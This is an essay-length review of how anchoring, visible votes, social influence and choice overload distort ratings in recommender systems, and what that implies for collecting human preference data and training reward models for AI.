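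Or people may trust the system and treat its prediction as information. The results for the "early stage" system support this, since the gap fell to 0.25 stars and was no longer significant. The journal version concludes that anchoring here is neither purely numerical nor a matter of priming. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the fall from 0.70 to 0.25 stars is only about 1.3 standard errors and so is not itself significant.

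Later work gives the trust explanation some more support. *Understanding effects of personalized vs aggregate ratings* (2016) compared a prediction for the individual with an average of other people's ratings, which can also act as an anchor. When people saw both, the personal prediction tended to dominate, and the total effect did not increase. If the pull were purely numerical, people would have no obvious reason to favour the number computed for them.

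The form of the number also matters, and trust alone doesn't explain this well. In *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game*, Bockstedt describes experiments with jokes in which a precise number or percentage strengthened the bias, while a thumbs-up or stars without a percentage produced considerably less bias. Perhaps people trust precise numbers more, or find them easier to copy onto a rating scale.

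Trusting a recommender before watching a film is often sensible. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* describes a field experiment on MovieLens that randomised recommendations for individual films and asked users what they expected of unseen films. Recommendations raised consumption by more than exposure alone would explain, which suggests that users treated them as information. After watching, however, a viewer knows her own reaction better than the algorithm does. If she still adjusts her rating towards the prediction, the rating partly reflects the system's guess instead of her opinion.

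### A recommendation chosen at random

An anchor can also be a recommended product with no predicted rating. In *Investigating Mere-Presence Effects of Recommendations on the Consumer Choice Process*, Köcher, Jannach and colleagues (2016) asked 164 people to choose from 18 backpacks in one fictitious online shop and 239 people to choose from 24 hotels in another. Half of each group saw one randomly chosen item marked as a recommendation.

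Only 6.7% of people in the backpack shop and 3.8% in the hotel shop chose the recommended item, close to the 5.6% and 4.2% expected from random picking. But people did choose items that resembled it. Those who saw a light backpack recommended (1.7 to 2.8 kg) chose one weighing 2.26 kg on average, and those who saw a heavy one (2.9 to 4.0 kg) chose one weighing 2.60 kg. Their choices also moved towards the recommended backpack in volume and price. Hotel choices moved towards the recommended hotel in price, distance from the centre and community rating, but not in number of stars. People who said they knew the products well were influenced about as much as everyone else.

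A shop that counted only how often people bought the recommended item would have concluded that the recommendation had no effect. The experiment doesn't show whether people trusted the recommendation or just looked at that item first and compared the others with it. Marking a random item with a coloured border, without the word "recommendation", would help distinguish these explanations. The participants were mostly students, and none of them had to pay for a backpack.

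In the backpack shop, the random recommendation made people more confident in their choice and made choosing feel easier. Developers should therefore be wary of treating confidence as a sign that an interface is collecting better answers.

### When a rating becomes the next prediction

Recommender systems use ratings to make their next predictions, so an anchored rating can change the next anchor. Suppose a woman would give a film 3 stars if she saw no number. The system's estimate is also 3, but it displays its estimate plus 1, and her rating moves 30% of the way from 3 to the number she sees. These weights are invented, though 30% is within the range of the experiments above. She sees 4 and reports 3.30. The system adopts 3.30 as its new estimate and displays 4.30, so she reports 3.39. Each new report follows the same rule:

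new report = 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × (previous report + 1)

The third report is 3.42, and later reports settle near 3.43, where each new report equals the previous one. In general, if people give weight w to the number and the system always adds d, the final shift is wd/(1 − w). Here the feedback adds only 0.13 stars to the initial shift of 0.30, because each change is 30% of the previous one. If w were 0.8, the final shift would be four stars, which would put her rating above the top of the scale.

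A system that displays its estimates unaltered recovers from a single mistake. If it starts from a wrong estimate of 4, it gets successive reports of 3.30, 3.09 and 3.03, and its estimate returns to 3. The error lasts only if something keeps pushing the number up, such as a retailer inflating predictions for stock it wants to clear. Selection can also do this, even when the displayed predictions are unaltered, because a system that displays only the items with the highest predictions will disproportionately display ones it has overestimated.

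Once her reported ratings have settled at 3.43, they match the system's estimate exactly, so developers who compare the two will find no error, even though her unanchored opinion is still 3. Adomavicius and colleagues call this contamination of ratings by recommendations "preference pollution" in *Recommender Systems, Ground Truth, and Preference Pollution* (2022). In 2014, they had tried to remove the bias from ratings already collected.

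The calculation simplifies in two ways. First, it has one person rate the same film repeatedly, which few people do. In practice, her inflated rating raises the predictions that users with similar tastes see before giving their own ratings. Second, the formula treats a rating as an average of the person's opinion and the displayed number. If people did average, their ratings should vary less when they see an accurate prediction than when they see none. In the second television experiment, however, the standard deviation was 0.96 with an accurate prediction and 0.94 with none, though groups of about 50 people are too small to rule out a modest reduction.

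### The item judged just before

People may anchor on their previous judgement even when the page shows no ratings. Yang, Zhang and Zhou (2012), in *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting*, looked for this in about a million ratings from MovieLens and 27,000 from WikiLens, a site where users rated anything from films to beer. After rating a film whose average rating was below 2 stars, MovieLens users gave the next film 2.72 stars on average. After a film whose average was above 4.5, they gave the next one 4.16.

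Nearly all of that difference comes from which films people rated next. Compared with each film's average, ratings were only 0.05 stars lower after a very bad film and 0.03 higher after a very good one. On WikiLens the shifts were 0.07 and 0.06. If a previous film does act as an anchor, its average effect is much smaller than that of a displayed number.

Yang and colleagues' main evidence comes from whole sequences of ratings. They adjusted each rating for the film and the user, then measured the correlation between each adjusted rating and the next. The correlation was positive for more than 70% of users, but for fewer than half when they shuffled each user's ratings.

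But their adjustment doesn't remove the effect of a film's quality. They added the rating minus the film's average to the rating minus the user's average. Suppose a user who averages 3.5 gives 4.5 to a film that everyone else also gives 4.5. The film part is 0 and the user part is 1, so her adjusted rating is +1 even though she agrees with everyone. If she rates several good films in a row, her adjusted ratings will all be high without any anchoring. Yang and colleagues say that other adjustments, including subtracting only the film's average, gave qualitatively similar results, but they don't publish those numbers. Even subtracting only the film's average would leave a run of high ratings from a user who likes horror more than most people do and rates five horror films in one evening. To separate anchoring from these effects, an experiment would have to randomise the order of the films.

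An AI developer can easily test whether the preceding item influences an annotator's judgement, because the developer chooses the order in which annotators see responses. If the same response gets a different score after an excellent response than after a poor one, the preceding item is influencing the judgement.

### Labels that a model fills in first

In AI labelling, the closest equivalent of a displayed prediction is an answer that a model suggests before the annotator gives her own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop* (2025) describes a pre-registered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks, some with labels suggested by a language model. It covered two datasets and two models. Annotators adopted the suggestions often enough to move the distribution of labels towards the model's. They worked no faster than people without suggestions but reported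 more confidence.

Moving towards a model's suggestion need not be a mistake. If the task is to find the date in an invoice, the model may well be right. But in a subjective task, developers want to know what people think, and an answer that has moved towards the model's tells them less about that.

The experiment also shows how the accuracy problem from the film example affects AI evaluation. Models' F1 scores were much higher when the researchers graded them against labels made with suggestions than against unassisted labels, by as much as 0.56 for some labels. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds.) A developer who lets people "approve" a model's labels and then tests the model on them will overestimate how much it agrees with people.

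These annotators were labeling texts, and the effect could be larger or smaller when people compare two responses. Still, an interface that preselects "A is better" based on an LLM judge's verdict would give annotators much the same kind of suggestion. Developers should not assume that an answer is independent of the suggestion just because the annotator could have changed it.

### The opening of a response

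Lambert uses "prefix bias" for cases where the beginning of a response disproportionately influences the preference. A confident first paragraph might lead an annotator to read the rest charitably. She might also stop reading there, which could produce the same choice but isn't anchoring. Sometimes the opening should carry more weight because it contains the answer the user asked for. To measure the bias in people, researchers could swap the openings of two responses of different quality and check that annotators read to the end.

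Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, use the same term for something else. They added sentences such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the start of responses and measured how this changed a reward model's preferences. The preferences in much of the training data came from the upvotes of Reddit users, who never saw the added sentences.

Kumar and colleagues trained a reward model based on Llama 2 7B on answers from a legal advice forum, then had it score two copies of the same answer with different openings. An unbiased model would score each copy higher half the time. This one scored the copy beginning "I am a woman." above the copy beginning "I am a man." about 90% of the time, and above the copy with no added sentence about 99% of the time. It also scored the "I am a man." copy above the one with no added sentence about 93% of the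 time, so much of the effect seems to come from having any such opening, whatever the gender. The model may have learnt that forum users upvote people who begin by saying who they are, though the test doesn't show this.

The effect was smaller when the two answers differed in quality. When neither answer was altered, the reward model scored the one with more upvotes higher 79% of the time. That rate fell by 18 percentage points when only the less popular answer began with "I am a woman." and rose by 9 points when only the more popular answer did. The model still scored the more popular answer higher most of the time, but the added sentence changed the result often enough to matter in training.

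Kumar and colleagues found the bias in all seven model architectures they tried on this forum's data and argue that it comes from the datasets. This is a reason to check how reward models treat openings, but it isn't evidence that people judge responses by their first lines. Even if people read every response in full before choosing, a reward model can learn to rely on openings if good answers in the data happen to begin in similar ways.

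### What a choice between two responses removes

A typical comparison screen shows no predicted rating, so it removes the anchor for which the evidence is strongest. It also protects against anchors that raise or lower both scores equally. Suppose an annotator has just read a terrible response, which makes both responses in the next pair seem half a point better to her. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between their scores, and (r_A + 0.5) − (r_B + 0.5) equals r_A − r_B. If she scored responses one at a time, as the participants in PRISM did, the data would include the extra half point.

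The protection fails when an anchor favours one response. If two responses are equally good and a suggested label makes A seem half a point better, people will choose A 62% of the time at β = 1. Showing a reward model's scores next to the responses would reintroduce the displayed number as an anchor, even more directly. An appealing opening can also favour one response, and annotators may judge the second response they read against the first.

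An earlier pair can affect the two responses in the next pair unequally if it changes what the annotator pays attention to. After reading a response with a dangerous drug-dose error, she may give more weight to caution in the next pair and so favour the more careful response. Randomising the order of tasks for each annotator would stop the same pair from always following the one with the error, making the effect more like noise across the panel.

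Many comparison screens also ask how much better the preferred response is. This scale has no natural unit, so an annotator who has just called a very large difference "much better" may call the next, moderate one only "slightly better". This does no harm when developers ignore the strength of the preference in training, as most do. But *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" pairs, and under that filter the pair an annotator saw earlier could determine whether her next choice enters the training data.

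## Seeing other people's preferences before giving one's own

Preference visibility means whether, and when, a person can see other people's preferences before giving her own. A colleague's rating can act as an anchor, like the predicted ratings on MovieLens. The colleague may also know something she doesn't. If he gives a restaurant 1 out of 5 because it made him ill, she should take that into account. He may also dislike being contradicted, which gives her a reason to say 2 when she thinks 4, even if she has learnt nothing from him.

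When a user sees another person's rating before giving her own, information and social pressure both move her rating towards the one she saw, so the ratings alone don't show which caused the shift. Keeping her rating private helps to separate the two, because she then feels little pressure and most of any remaining shift comes from information or plain anchoring. In many group experiments, however, members who can see the others' ratings also know that the others can see theirs.

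### Combining several people's preferences

Much of this research concerns group recommenders, which combine several people's preferences into one suggestion, such as a restaurant for a dinner with friends. *Choicla*, by Stettinger and Felfernig, describes a program that offers several rules for combining preferences, including the average rating and "least misery", which judges each option by its lowest rating. If Ana, Ben and Carla rate a pizzeria 5, 5 and 1, and a Thai restaurant 3, 3 and 4, the average favours the pizzeria (3.67 to 3.33). Least misery favours the Thai restaurant, because its lowest rating is 3 and the pizzeria's is 1.

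But that rule can protect Carla only if she says she would hate the pizzeria. If she sees the two 5s first and enters 4, the pizzeria wins under both rules. She may have a good reason to enter 4, such as caring more about her friends' evening than about the food. Jameson, Baldes and Kleinbauer note in *Enhancing Mutual Awareness in Group Recommender Systems* that whether someone accepts a group recommendation can depend on what she believes about the other members' evaluations and motives. This is an argument for showing people each other's views. Choicla makes the visibility of preferences a setting, partly because people arranging a meeting need to see who can come when.

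Giving way to others is often considerate when friends are choosing a dinner to share, but it makes annotation data less accurate, because the developer wants to know what each annotator thinks of the two responses.

### Student teams choosing what to build

Felfernig, Zehentner and colleagues (2012), in *Group Decision Support for Requirements Negotiation*, tested the effect of seeing teammates' preferences with 293 computer science students in 56 teams at Graz University of Technology. Each team had to settle questions about its software project, such as what kind of user interface to build. Members entered their preferences in a program, and a project manager recorded the team's decision there. In two of the program's four versions, members could see each other's preferences. One of those two versions, and one of the other two, also displayed a recommendation based on majority rule.

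When everyone could see members' preferences, those preferences were closer to the team's final decision (an average distance of 0.28, against 0.43 when they were hidden), and members changed them less often. Felfernig and colleagues attribute the smaller distance to members following their teammates, and the fewer changes to their reluctance to go back on an opinion they had made public. But the distance could also shrink without anyone conforming, because a manager who can see what the team wants can pick something closer to it. And members may make fewer changes because they saw their teammates' preferences before entering their own and adapted straight away. Visibility had no significant effect on how students rated the program's usability or its support for their decision.

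Stettinger, Felfernig and colleagues (2015), in *Counteracting Anchoring Effects in Group Decision Making*, instead varied when team members could see each other's ratings. They studied 229 students in 45 teams of five or six, each building an online game. Every team had to choose five of ten additional requirements, such as a global high-score list. Members rated each requirement for risk, effort and profit in Choicla, which was also their only channel for discussing the decision. Ratings became visible after one member had finished in 12 teams, after two in another 12, after three in 10, and only after everyone had finished in the other 11. In a team of five, this meant that four, three, two or none of the members could see somebody else's ratings before giving their own.

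The earlier the ratings became visible, the less they varied, which Stettinger and colleagues treat as a sign of anchoring. Teams whose ratings stayed hidden for longer wrote more comments. Afterwards, members answered four questions on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 was best:

| Average answer | Visible after one member | After two | After three | After all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the decision | 2.87 | 3.01 | 3.31 | 3.73 |
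| Quality of decision support | 1.75 | 2.20 | 2.83 | 3.72 |
| How easy the decision was to understand | 3.44 | 3.54 | 3.79 | 4.04 |
| How well it considered one's own preferences | 3.02 | 3.55 | 3.91 | 4.16 |

All four averages rise at every step, but their exact sizes are doubtful. Answers between 1 and 5 that average 1.75 cannot have a standard deviation above about 1.6, but the published value is 1.77. The satisfaction scores are also inconsistent. The experiment required about half of the teams to explain their final decision. Among teams whose ratings became visible after two members, the six that had to explain averaged 4.01 and the other six averaged 2.87. The average for all twelve should be about 3.4, but the published figure is 3.01.

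If the separate scores are right, having to explain mattered about as much as hiding the ratings. Teams that had to explain their decision scored 3.67 for satisfaction even when ratings became visible after one member had rated, compared with 3.22 for teams that hid ratings until the end but didn't have to explain.

Members of a team all judged the same decision, so the comparison rests on 10 to 12 teams per timing, which is much weaker evidence than 229 separate opinions would be. Stettinger and colleagues also did not check whether the teams with hidden ratings chose better requirements. They infer better decisions from the livelier discussion, relying on earlier work in psychology. For learning individual preferences, the reduced variation matters more than the satisfaction scores. Some of the reduction may come from later members learning something useful from the first, but the ratings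 no longer show what those members would have said on their own.

### Changing a rating to steer the group

Visible ratings also help a group member who wants to manipulate the result. Suppose four colleagues have given proposal A 15 points in total and proposal B 13. The fifth thinks A deserves 3 and B deserves 4. If she enters those ratings, A wins by 18 to 17. If she can see the totals, she may enter 1 and 5 instead, and B wins by 18 to 16. Seeing the totals hasn't changed her opinion of either proposal, but her ratings now exaggerate how much she prefers B.

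Hiding the totals makes it harder for a group member to know when exaggerating will work. Another remedy is to let the other members see how she changes her ratings. *User Interfaces for Counteracting Decision Manipulation in Group Recommender Systems* (2019) compared screens that revealed these changes in varying detail, and the screen that showed the most detail discouraged manipulation best. A program can still keep first ratings hidden until everyone has answered, then show every later change.

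*More Than the Sum of Its Members* (Jameson, 2004) discusses manipulation-proof rules for combining group members' preferences. Using the median instead of the average prevents some manipulation. A member who already rates an option below the group's median can't lower that median by changing her rating to 1.

### One early vote on a public website

The votes a user sees on a public site come mostly from strangers, so there is less pressure to please anyone in particular. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested the effect of a single vote on a news site where users vote comments up or down. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers randomly gave some comments a false up-vote and others a false down-vote, and left the rest alone.

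The next person to view a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up. If 5% of viewers would otherwise have done so, 6.6% would now do so. These comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average. A false down-vote attracted more down-votes, but other users also corrected it with up-votes, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

False up-votes could have raised the final ratings without changing anyone's opinion, by mainly encouraging people who like most comments to vote. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says the researchers checked this by following the same users over time, including when they chose not to vote. The false votes attracted more voters, but he found little evidence that they attracted a different type of voter. Within groups of similar users, the false votes changed the proportion of up-votes. He concludes that changes of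 opinion explain at least a significant part of the effect.

MIT News reports that false up-votes snowballed on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on stories about economics, IT, fun or general news. Duncan Watts, a social influence researcher who did not work on the study, asked whether the tendency towards up-votes was specific to this site.

In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) gave random votes to Reddit posts and comments and recorded their scores four days later, excluding the votes they had added. An up-vote raised the final score of posts by 11% on average, and a down-vote lowered it by 5%. For comments, a down-vote lowered the final score by 37%, with no sign that users corrected for it as they had in the study by Muchnik and colleagues. An up-vote did not significantly raise the average score of comments,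 although some statistical tests did find a difference.

Reddit's ranking makes these results harder to interpret. It puts posts and comments with high scores near the top, so a down-vote also reduces the number of people who see a comment. Its score can then stay low even if everyone who sees it judges it independently. The site in the earlier experiment ordered comments by time, so a false vote didn't change a comment's position.

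Another problem with the comment experiment is that its groups differ too much in size. The program was supposed to assign comments to each group with equal probability, but 35,704 comments received an up-vote and only 28,952 received no vote. Chance would almost never produce such a large gap, so either the assignment went wrong or comments dropped out unevenly. The groups of posts were well balanced, so the smaller effects found for posts are more trustworthy.

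People may not notice this influence. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users said that other people's votes had little effect on their own. Asking annotators whether they felt influenced is therefore a poor way to check for it.

A more direct check is to record people's ratings before and after they see the average rating. Krishnan and colleagues did this in 2014 on the California Report Card, a website meant to encourage political engagement. In 9,390 ratings, they found statistically significant evidence that people conformed. They also fitted a model to predict how ratings would change, and reported that it reduced the bias by 76%.

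However, movement towards the average does not prove influence. Someone who gives an unusually harsh rating by accident tends to give a milder one the second time, whether or not she has seen the average. Researchers can measure this effect with a comparison group that rates twice without seeing the average.

### Asking first and discussing afterwards

The argument for hiding other people's answers assumes that a developer wants each annotator's own preference, whereas friends choosing a restaurant need a decision they can all accept.

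The next premise is that independent answers contain more information than answers given after seeing other people's. *Quantifying herding effects in crowd wisdom* calls the independence of opinions a key prerequisite for benefiting from the wisdom of crowds. If five annotators, judging alone, would each pick the more accurate of two responses 70% of the time, a majority of their independent votes would be right 84% of the time. When all five agreed, they would be wrong only 1.4% of the time.

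Suppose the same annotators vote in turn, each seeing the earlier votes. If the first two pick A, the third should follow them even if she would have picked B on her own, because two judgements are better evidence than one. The fourth and fifth should follow for the same reason. The developer gets five votes for A, but only the first two annotators' judgements affected the result, which is wrong 16% of the time. The last three annotators each made the choice most likely to be right, but the developer should not count their votes as further evidence.

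The third premise is that people move towards the views they see. The experiments with student teams and on public sites support this, though the effect varies with the topic and the site. Finally, hiding other people's answers is easier than working out afterwards what someone would have said without seeing them. A developer who stores only the influenced answer can't look up the original, and a model like Krishnan and colleagues' can only estimate it.

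However, seeing other people's views can correct mistakes. Felfernig, Atas and colleagues (2018), in *Biases in Group Decisions*, acknowledge that the members of a group together often have more relevant knowledge than any one of them. If only one annotator out of five knows that a response recommends a dangerous drug dose, independent voting may produce a 4–1 majority for that response. After a short discussion, all five might reject it. Hiding votes also doesn't correct an error that all the annotators share.

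The developer can get most of the benefit of discussion by collecting independent answers first, then letting annotators see each other's answers, explain their reasons and answer again. The developer stores both sets, because the second is better if four people change their votes after the fifth explains the correct dose, but the first is a better record of what people think if they change their votes after learning only that they were outvoted. The 2018 review also cites evidence that groups exchange more relevant information when members' preferences stay hidden at first. However, the procedure takes more time, and people may be reluctant to abandon an answer once they have given it. For a question of taste, such as whether a poem is funny, there may be no mistake for the discussion to correct.

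### Where annotators learn what others think

Visible votes can directly influence AI training data that comes from a public forum. The reward models that Kumar and colleagues tested for prefix bias were trained largely on Reddit votes. Reddit users can usually see a comment's score before voting, so an early vote could help determine which of two answers a reward model learns to score higher.

Annotators can learn about other people's judgements indirectly, although an ordinary comparison screen doesn't show them other annotators' votes. In a calibration session, they judge the same responses and compare their verdicts. Guidelines may contain worked examples with the verdicts the developer considers right. The developer may also mix in questions with known answers and warn or remove annotators who get them wrong. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen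 and Orchard, 2025) cites research showing that the instructions written by a dataset's creators may influence annotators and lead developers to overestimate a model's performance.

Sometimes the purpose of showing annotators other people's preferences is to teach a standard. If the guidelines say that an invented citation counts heavily against a response, an annotator who prefers a response containing one has made a mistake, and a worked example can help her. A check question is also reasonable if one response says that 17 × 6 is 112 and the other gives the right answer. But if the "known" answer is just whichever of two poems most earlier annotators preferred, the check penalises people for having different taste.

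Developers can also select annotators by how much they agree, which changes the panel's overall judgements even if nobody sees anyone else's answer. Lodoen and Orchard, summarising earlier papers, report that OpenAI selected annotators who agreed with each other at a high rate (76%), and that another team used a "super group" who agreed closely with experts. Anthropic instead selected for strong writing skills, and its annotators agreed less often (63%). These rates can't be used to rank quality, because some pairs of responses are much harder to judge than others.

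Agreement with experts is a sensible criterion where the experts know more, but agreement with other candidates can favour the majority. If 70 of 100 candidates always prefer a terse response to a chatty one and the other 30 always prefer the opposite, each person in the larger group agrees with 69 of the other 99, and each person in the smaller group with only 29. A developer who requires 50% agreement will hire all of the larger group and none of the smaller. The panel will be unanimous, and the reward model will learn that terse responses are much better, although 30 of the 100 candidates preferred chatty ones.

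Paying annotators for agreement gives them a reason to hide their preferences. If an annotator prefers A but expects 60% of the others to pick B, then B gives her a better chance of a bonus for matching someone else's answer. She only has to guess what others will like, without seeing any votes. If everyone guesses the same way, the answers will look highly reliable even though many are insincere.

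The experiments on student teams and public websites don't measure how much any of these practices changes judgements of AI responses. To test calibration, a developer could randomly split annotators into three groups and show the first only the majority's verdicts, the second the verdicts and the reasons for them, and the third neither. All three would then judge new pairs without seeing any votes. If the second group applied the standard better than the others, it would have learnt something from the reasons. To test for copying, the developer could show some annotators a false majority in favour of a response that breaks the guidelines. Annotators who had learnt the standard should still reject that response.

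## Choice overload and the number of options to compare

Choice overload occurs when having more options, or more similar ones, makes choosing harder or less satisfying. An annotator might have to choose between two responses on one screen and rank nine on another, which may be too many to compare.

Fatigue and a heavy reading load can produce symptoms similar to those of choice overload. An annotator may struggle with her fortieth comparison of the day because she is tired, even if it involves only two responses. She may also struggle with her first comparison if each response runs to 2,000 words. Shorter sessions would reduce fatigue and shorter responses would reduce the reading load, but neither would make it easier to choose among nine responses of similar quality.

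### Six jams or twenty-four

The best-known evidence for choice overload comes from a grocery shop experiment that Iyengar and Lepper published in 2000, recounted in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010). A tasting table held either 6 or 24 exotic jams, and everyone who approached it received a coupon. More people approached the larger display, but only 3% of them used the coupon to buy a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. The larger display may have attracted more casual browsers, but that could hardly explain a tenfold difference.

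Iyengar and Lepper also had people choose a chocolate from either 6 or 30. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it more difficult and frustrating. They rated the chocolate they chose at 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for people who chose from 6. Only 12% of them accepted a box of chocolates instead of money as payment, compared with 48% of those who chose from 6.

Psychologists have suggested several reasons for choice overload. In a larger set, the best options tend to be more alike, so comparing them takes more effort. The second-best option is also more tempting, so people may regret rejecting it, and a large display can raise expectations that no option meets. Only the effort of comparing is an obvious concern for human feedback on AI responses. An annotator doesn't keep the response she chooses, so she has little reason to regret rejecting another.

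### Five films or twenty

Recommender systems are a natural place to look for choice overload because they fill a list with things the user will probably like. Bollen and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding choice overload in recommender systems*, tested this with 174 people from a Dutch panel of students and recent graduates. Participants rated at least ten films, and an algorithm then predicted which others they would like. Each person chose one film from one of three lists:

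- the five films with the highest predictions;
- the top 20;
- the top five plus 15 much weaker ones, ranked from 99th to 1,499th.

They then answered questions about the list, the difficulty of choosing and their satisfaction with the chosen film.

People found the top 20 films more varied than the top five, and therefore more attractive, but also harder to choose from. The added attractiveness raised satisfaction about as much as the added difficulty lowered it. People searched more and took longer when the list was long and full of good films. The list padded with weaker films was less attractive than the top five, yet people were about as satisfied with their choice, perhaps because the film they picked looked good compared with the others.

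"About as satisfied" does not rule out a moderate difference, because with roughly 58 people per list, the margin of error on the difference between two lists is about 0.36 standard deviations. The explanation is less certain than the result, because Bollen and colleagues could randomly assign the lists but not how attractive people found them or how difficult they found the choice. Someone in a good mood might call the list attractive, the choice easy and the film excellent. People also gave their satisfaction scores right after choosing, before they could have watched the film.

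If similar options cause the difficulty, a developer can make the options more varied instead of removing some. *Understanding the role of latent feature diversification on choice difficulty and satisfaction* (Willemsen, Graus and Knijnenburg, 2016) used a recommender that describes each film by its position on a few dimensions learnt from people's ratings. The method selects films the user should like that lie further apart on those dimensions. People found small, diverse lists less effort to choose from than the usual lists of top predictions, and just as satisfying.

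Changing the layout of the options may have less effect. In *Examining Choice Overload across Single-list and Multi-list User Interfaces*, Starke, Sedkowska and colleagues compared three layouts of a recipe recommender with 150 users. They found no differences in satisfaction or in how hard the choice felt.

### The two meta-analyses

Scheibehenne and colleagues tried to repeat both classic experiments, using jam in an upscale German supermarket and exotic chocolates in a laboratory, and found no choice overload in either. They then combined 50 published and unpublished experiments, which had 5,036 participants in total and provided 63 comparisons between a smaller and a larger set of options. On average, the larger set made people worse off by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

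The number of options can matter in some settings even when its average effect is near zero. The estimated variance of the true effect between experiments was 0.12, a standard deviation of about 0.35. If the true effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between −0.66 and 0.70, so a larger set could do considerable harm or good, depending on the setting. But a few experiments with extreme results account for much of this spread. When Scheibehenne and colleagues removed the six highest and six lowest results, the average stayed near zero and the share of variation that chance could not explain fell from 68% to 22%. They also found that journal articles reported more overload than unpublished work, by 0.27 standard deviations.

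Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 observations from 7,202 people and came to a more positive conclusion. They found that overload is more likely under four conditions:

- the options are complex to compare;
- the decision itself is difficult;
- people are unsure what they prefer;
- people want to decide with little effort.

After taking these conditions into account, they found a significant overall effect of the number of options.

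The two findings are compatible. Suppose more options lower satisfaction by 0.4 standard deviations among people who don't know what they want and raise it by 0.4 among people who do. The average effect in a meta-analysis with equal numbers of both would be zero, even though the number of options affected everyone's satisfaction. Scheibehenne and colleagues found that people with expertise or clear prior preferences benefited from larger sets. They still disagree with Chernev and colleagues about whether overload can be predicted, because they could not find any set of conditions that reliably produces it.

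An experiment that varies a condition directly is more convincing than a meta-analysis that sorts past experiments by that condition, because past experiments also differ in their products, participants and procedures. Greifeneder and colleagues offered people 6 or 30 pencils, described by one attribute or six. According to Scheibehenne and colleagues, choosing from 30 pencils rather than 6 lowered satisfaction by 0.81 standard deviations when the descriptions covered six attributes, but did not lower it when they covered one. The pattern was similar for MP3 players. Other experiments found overload only when people had to hurry, when they knew they would have to justify their choice, or when the shop had not sorted the options into categories.

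By this account, annotators are fairly susceptible to overload. Two chatbot responses can differ in accuracy, tone, completeness and much else. Often neither is better in every respect, and the annotator may never have thought about the question before. Annotators paid by the task have a reason to hurry, and some developers also ask them to justify their choices in writing.

But the experiments mostly used much larger sets than an annotator sees. The smaller set had seven options on average and the larger one 34. The larger set had as few as ten options in only one of the 63 comparisons. In that experiment, Haynes offered people three or ten products and found overload only when he limited their time. So these experiments provide little evidence about the difference between comparing two responses and comparing four.

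### Two responses, four or nine

Annotators now typically compare two responses, but for InstructGPT, OpenAI had labelers rank four to nine responses to the same prompt in order to collect comparisons faster (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Ranking K responses implies a preference in each of K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36.

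A developer can also ask annotators to pick only the best and worst responses instead of ranking them all. If an annotator marks A as the best of four responses and D as the worst, then A beats the other three, and B and C both beat D. These two choices settle five of the six pairs, leaving only B against C. With nine responses, picking the best and worst settles 15 of the 36 pairs.

| Task, without ties | Responses to read | Pairs settled | Possible answers |
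|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Pick the best of four | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Pick the best and worst of four | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Rank four | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Rank nine | 9 | 36 | 362,880 |

Counting pairs overstates how much information an annotator gives by ranking responses. An annotator who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but it has only 362,880 possible results, whereas 36 separate choices between two responses have about 69 billion (2³⁶). The ranking can therefore convey at most 18.5 bits of information, compared with 36 for the separate choices.

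Rankings also hide inconsistent choices, which can be a sign of careless annotation. Comparing four responses in pairs takes six choices, which can come out in 64 ways. Of these, 40 contain a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. An annotator who chose at random in each pair would therefore produce a cycle 62.5% of the time, but if she ranked the four responses at random, her answers would look consistent. Some cycles instead reflect difficulty in weighing, for example, tone against accuracy, and a ranking hides those too.

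### One misreading, eight wrong pairs

Pairs from the same ranking share the annotator's mistakes. If she misses a dangerous error in the worst of nine responses and ranks that response first, all eight pairs that include it are wrong. If she had judged the 36 pairs on separate occasions, she might have missed the error once and caught it the other seven times.

This doesn't necessarily mean that rankings contain more mistakes on average. Suppose she has a 5% chance of misreading any response, and misreading a response spoils every pair that includes it. A pair is unspoiled only if she reads both responses correctly, so about 10% of pairs are spoiled (1 − 0.95²), however many responses are on the screen. But the spoiled pairs are clustered in some rankings. About 63% of rankings of nine responses contain no misreading, while each of the rest contains at least eight spoiled pairs.

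Clustered mistakes average out more slowly than independent ones. In this example, the share of spoiled pairs varies as much between rankings of nine responses as it would between batches of only four or five separately judged pairs. For rankings of four, the equivalent batch is about two pairs. Mistakes in comparing two responses, such as misjudging a close call, are less likely to spread to other pairs, so they harm rankings less.

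OpenAI's researchers encountered a related problem when training a reward model. Comparisons from the same ranking were so correlated that shuffling them into one dataset caused the model to overfit in a single pass, meaning it learned the particular examples too closely and did worse on new ones. When nine responses are ranked, each appears in eight pairs, so the model was trained on the same text repeatedly. The researchers solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

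Lambert explains that developers also average the loss over the pairs, so that each prompt contributes one grouped update. Otherwise a prompt with nine responses (36 pairs) would count six times as much as a prompt with four (6 pairs). Averaging keeps the 36 related pairs from counting as 36 independent pieces of evidence, but it can't correct the misread response's rank.

### Easy choices and informative ones

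The film experiments suggest that annotators would find very different responses easier to compare, and they would probably agree more, too. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper, reports significant disagreement among labelers, especially on similar outputs, even when they understood the task the same way and tried to be consistent. Pairs of similar outputs played a large part in training because both outputs came from the same version of the model.

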